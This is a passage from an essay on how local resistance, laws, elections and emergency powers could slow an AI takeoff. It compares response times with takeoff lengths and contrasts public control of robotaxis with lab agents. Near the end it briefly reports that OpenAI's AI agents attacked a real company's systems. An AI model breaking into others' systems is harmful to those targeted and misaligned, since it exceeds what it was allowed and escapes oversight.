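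Developers could get around the delays by putting robots in existing factories and warehouses, which usually requires no new decision about land. They could also seek a single approval for a very large industrial zone instead of one for each building, or move to a country that approved projects quickly. A national government might welcome them for military as well as economic reasons. Local resistance would slow the industrial stage most if many countries faced it at once, or if the places willing to build lacked power and materials.

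### How long resistance takes

Politicians and voters act at very different speeds. The table compares cases described earlier with takeoffs of three months, one year and five years. The last column gives the shortest of these takeoffs during which a similar response could finish.

| Response | Example | Time taken | Shortest takeoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agency suspends part of a service | California bars Waymo from freeways | 6 days after the first incident | Three months |
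| City moratorium | Aurora, from the first failed vote to adoption | About 3 months | One year |
| State law | Illinois ban on AI therapy | About 7 months | One year |
| Local referendum | Coweta County, from rezoning to the scheduled vote | About 9 months | One year |
| National election | Voters replace members of Congress | Up to 2 years | Five years |

The fastest response came from an agency that already had the power to act and was watching for problems. A governor can order a pause in a day, though enforcing it takes longer, as it did in Texas. A council can pass a moratorium at a single meeting if its members agree and have given proper notice. Responses that depend on persuading a majority or writing a new law take most of a year, even when they succeed.

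Congressional elections take place every two years, so whether voters get a say during a takeoff depends partly on when it starts. A three-month takeoff starting at a random time would have a one-in-eight chance of including an election, and a one-year takeoff would have an even chance. If a one-year takeoff began in January 2027, it would end ten months before the next election, in November 2028. A five-year takeoff would include at least two elections, so voters could elect people who opposed it in one and judge what they had done in the next.

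Even a campaign that finishes in time may have little effect. A moratorium like Aurora's would mostly stop buildings that couldn't have opened before a one-year takeoff ended. A state law on how employers use AI could have more effect within that year, because it would apply to software already in use. In a short takeoff, the rules and powers that exist beforehand matter much more than any campaign that starts once people notice the takeoff.

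### If the government declares a race

A president who believed another country was about to gain a decisive lead in AI might not let a county delay a data center. The United States has overridden local objections in a weapons race before. In 1942 the Army took about 59,000 acres in Tennessee for the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Around 3,000 people lost their homes, some with a few weeks' notice. The site became Oak Ridge, and in July 2025 the Department of Energy chose it as one of four federal sites for AI data centers. The federal government generally doesn't have to follow local zoning on its own land.

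In an emergency, the government could go further by taking private land, canceling hearings, or ordering suppliers to serve AI projects first. This would weaken local resistance most in the industrial stage, when developers would need many new sites. It would help less with other shortages, because an order can't immediately produce a transformer that takes three years to arrive.

Some politicians have recently moved in the opposite direction. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania once boasted about a $20 billion Amazon investment in his state. According to Axios, he then denounced "predatory developers" during his 2026 campaign and signed an order giving towns more say over data centers. But Shapiro wasn't acting in a declared emergency, and voters might accept much more if they believed the country was in danger.

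The length of the takeoff affects how risky it would be for the government to override local opposition. Ontario's Liberals took wind turbine decisions away from towns and lost votes near the turbines at the next election. In a five-year takeoff, American politicians would have to expect similar losses. In a three-month takeoff, the government could finish before voters could object. A government frightened by an accident could also use emergency powers against AI companies and stop training at every laboratory. That would affect the research itself, which no local moratorium can do.

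### Safer cars and hidden systems

People might also resist the wrong machines. Washington, D.C., has kept out driverless cars, although the best evidence suggests that they crash less often than human drivers on city streets. But AI agents can work inside a laboratory without any public vote, even if they can break into another company's systems.

The two cases show how unevenly public authority applies. The California DMV will decide when Waymo's cars may return to freeways, whereas OpenAI chose its own remedies and decided when to resume training. Waymo says the incidents that led to the freeway ban caused no injuries, while OpenAI's agents had attacked a real company.

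Opposing robotaxis doesn't necessarily cause people to neglect AI laboratories. Washington's council members could keep driverless cars out of their city, but they had no power over OpenAI's training runs, and approving the cars wouldn't have given them any. The two issues would compete for attention only if national politicians had limited time for AI and spent most of it on the machines that voters could see.
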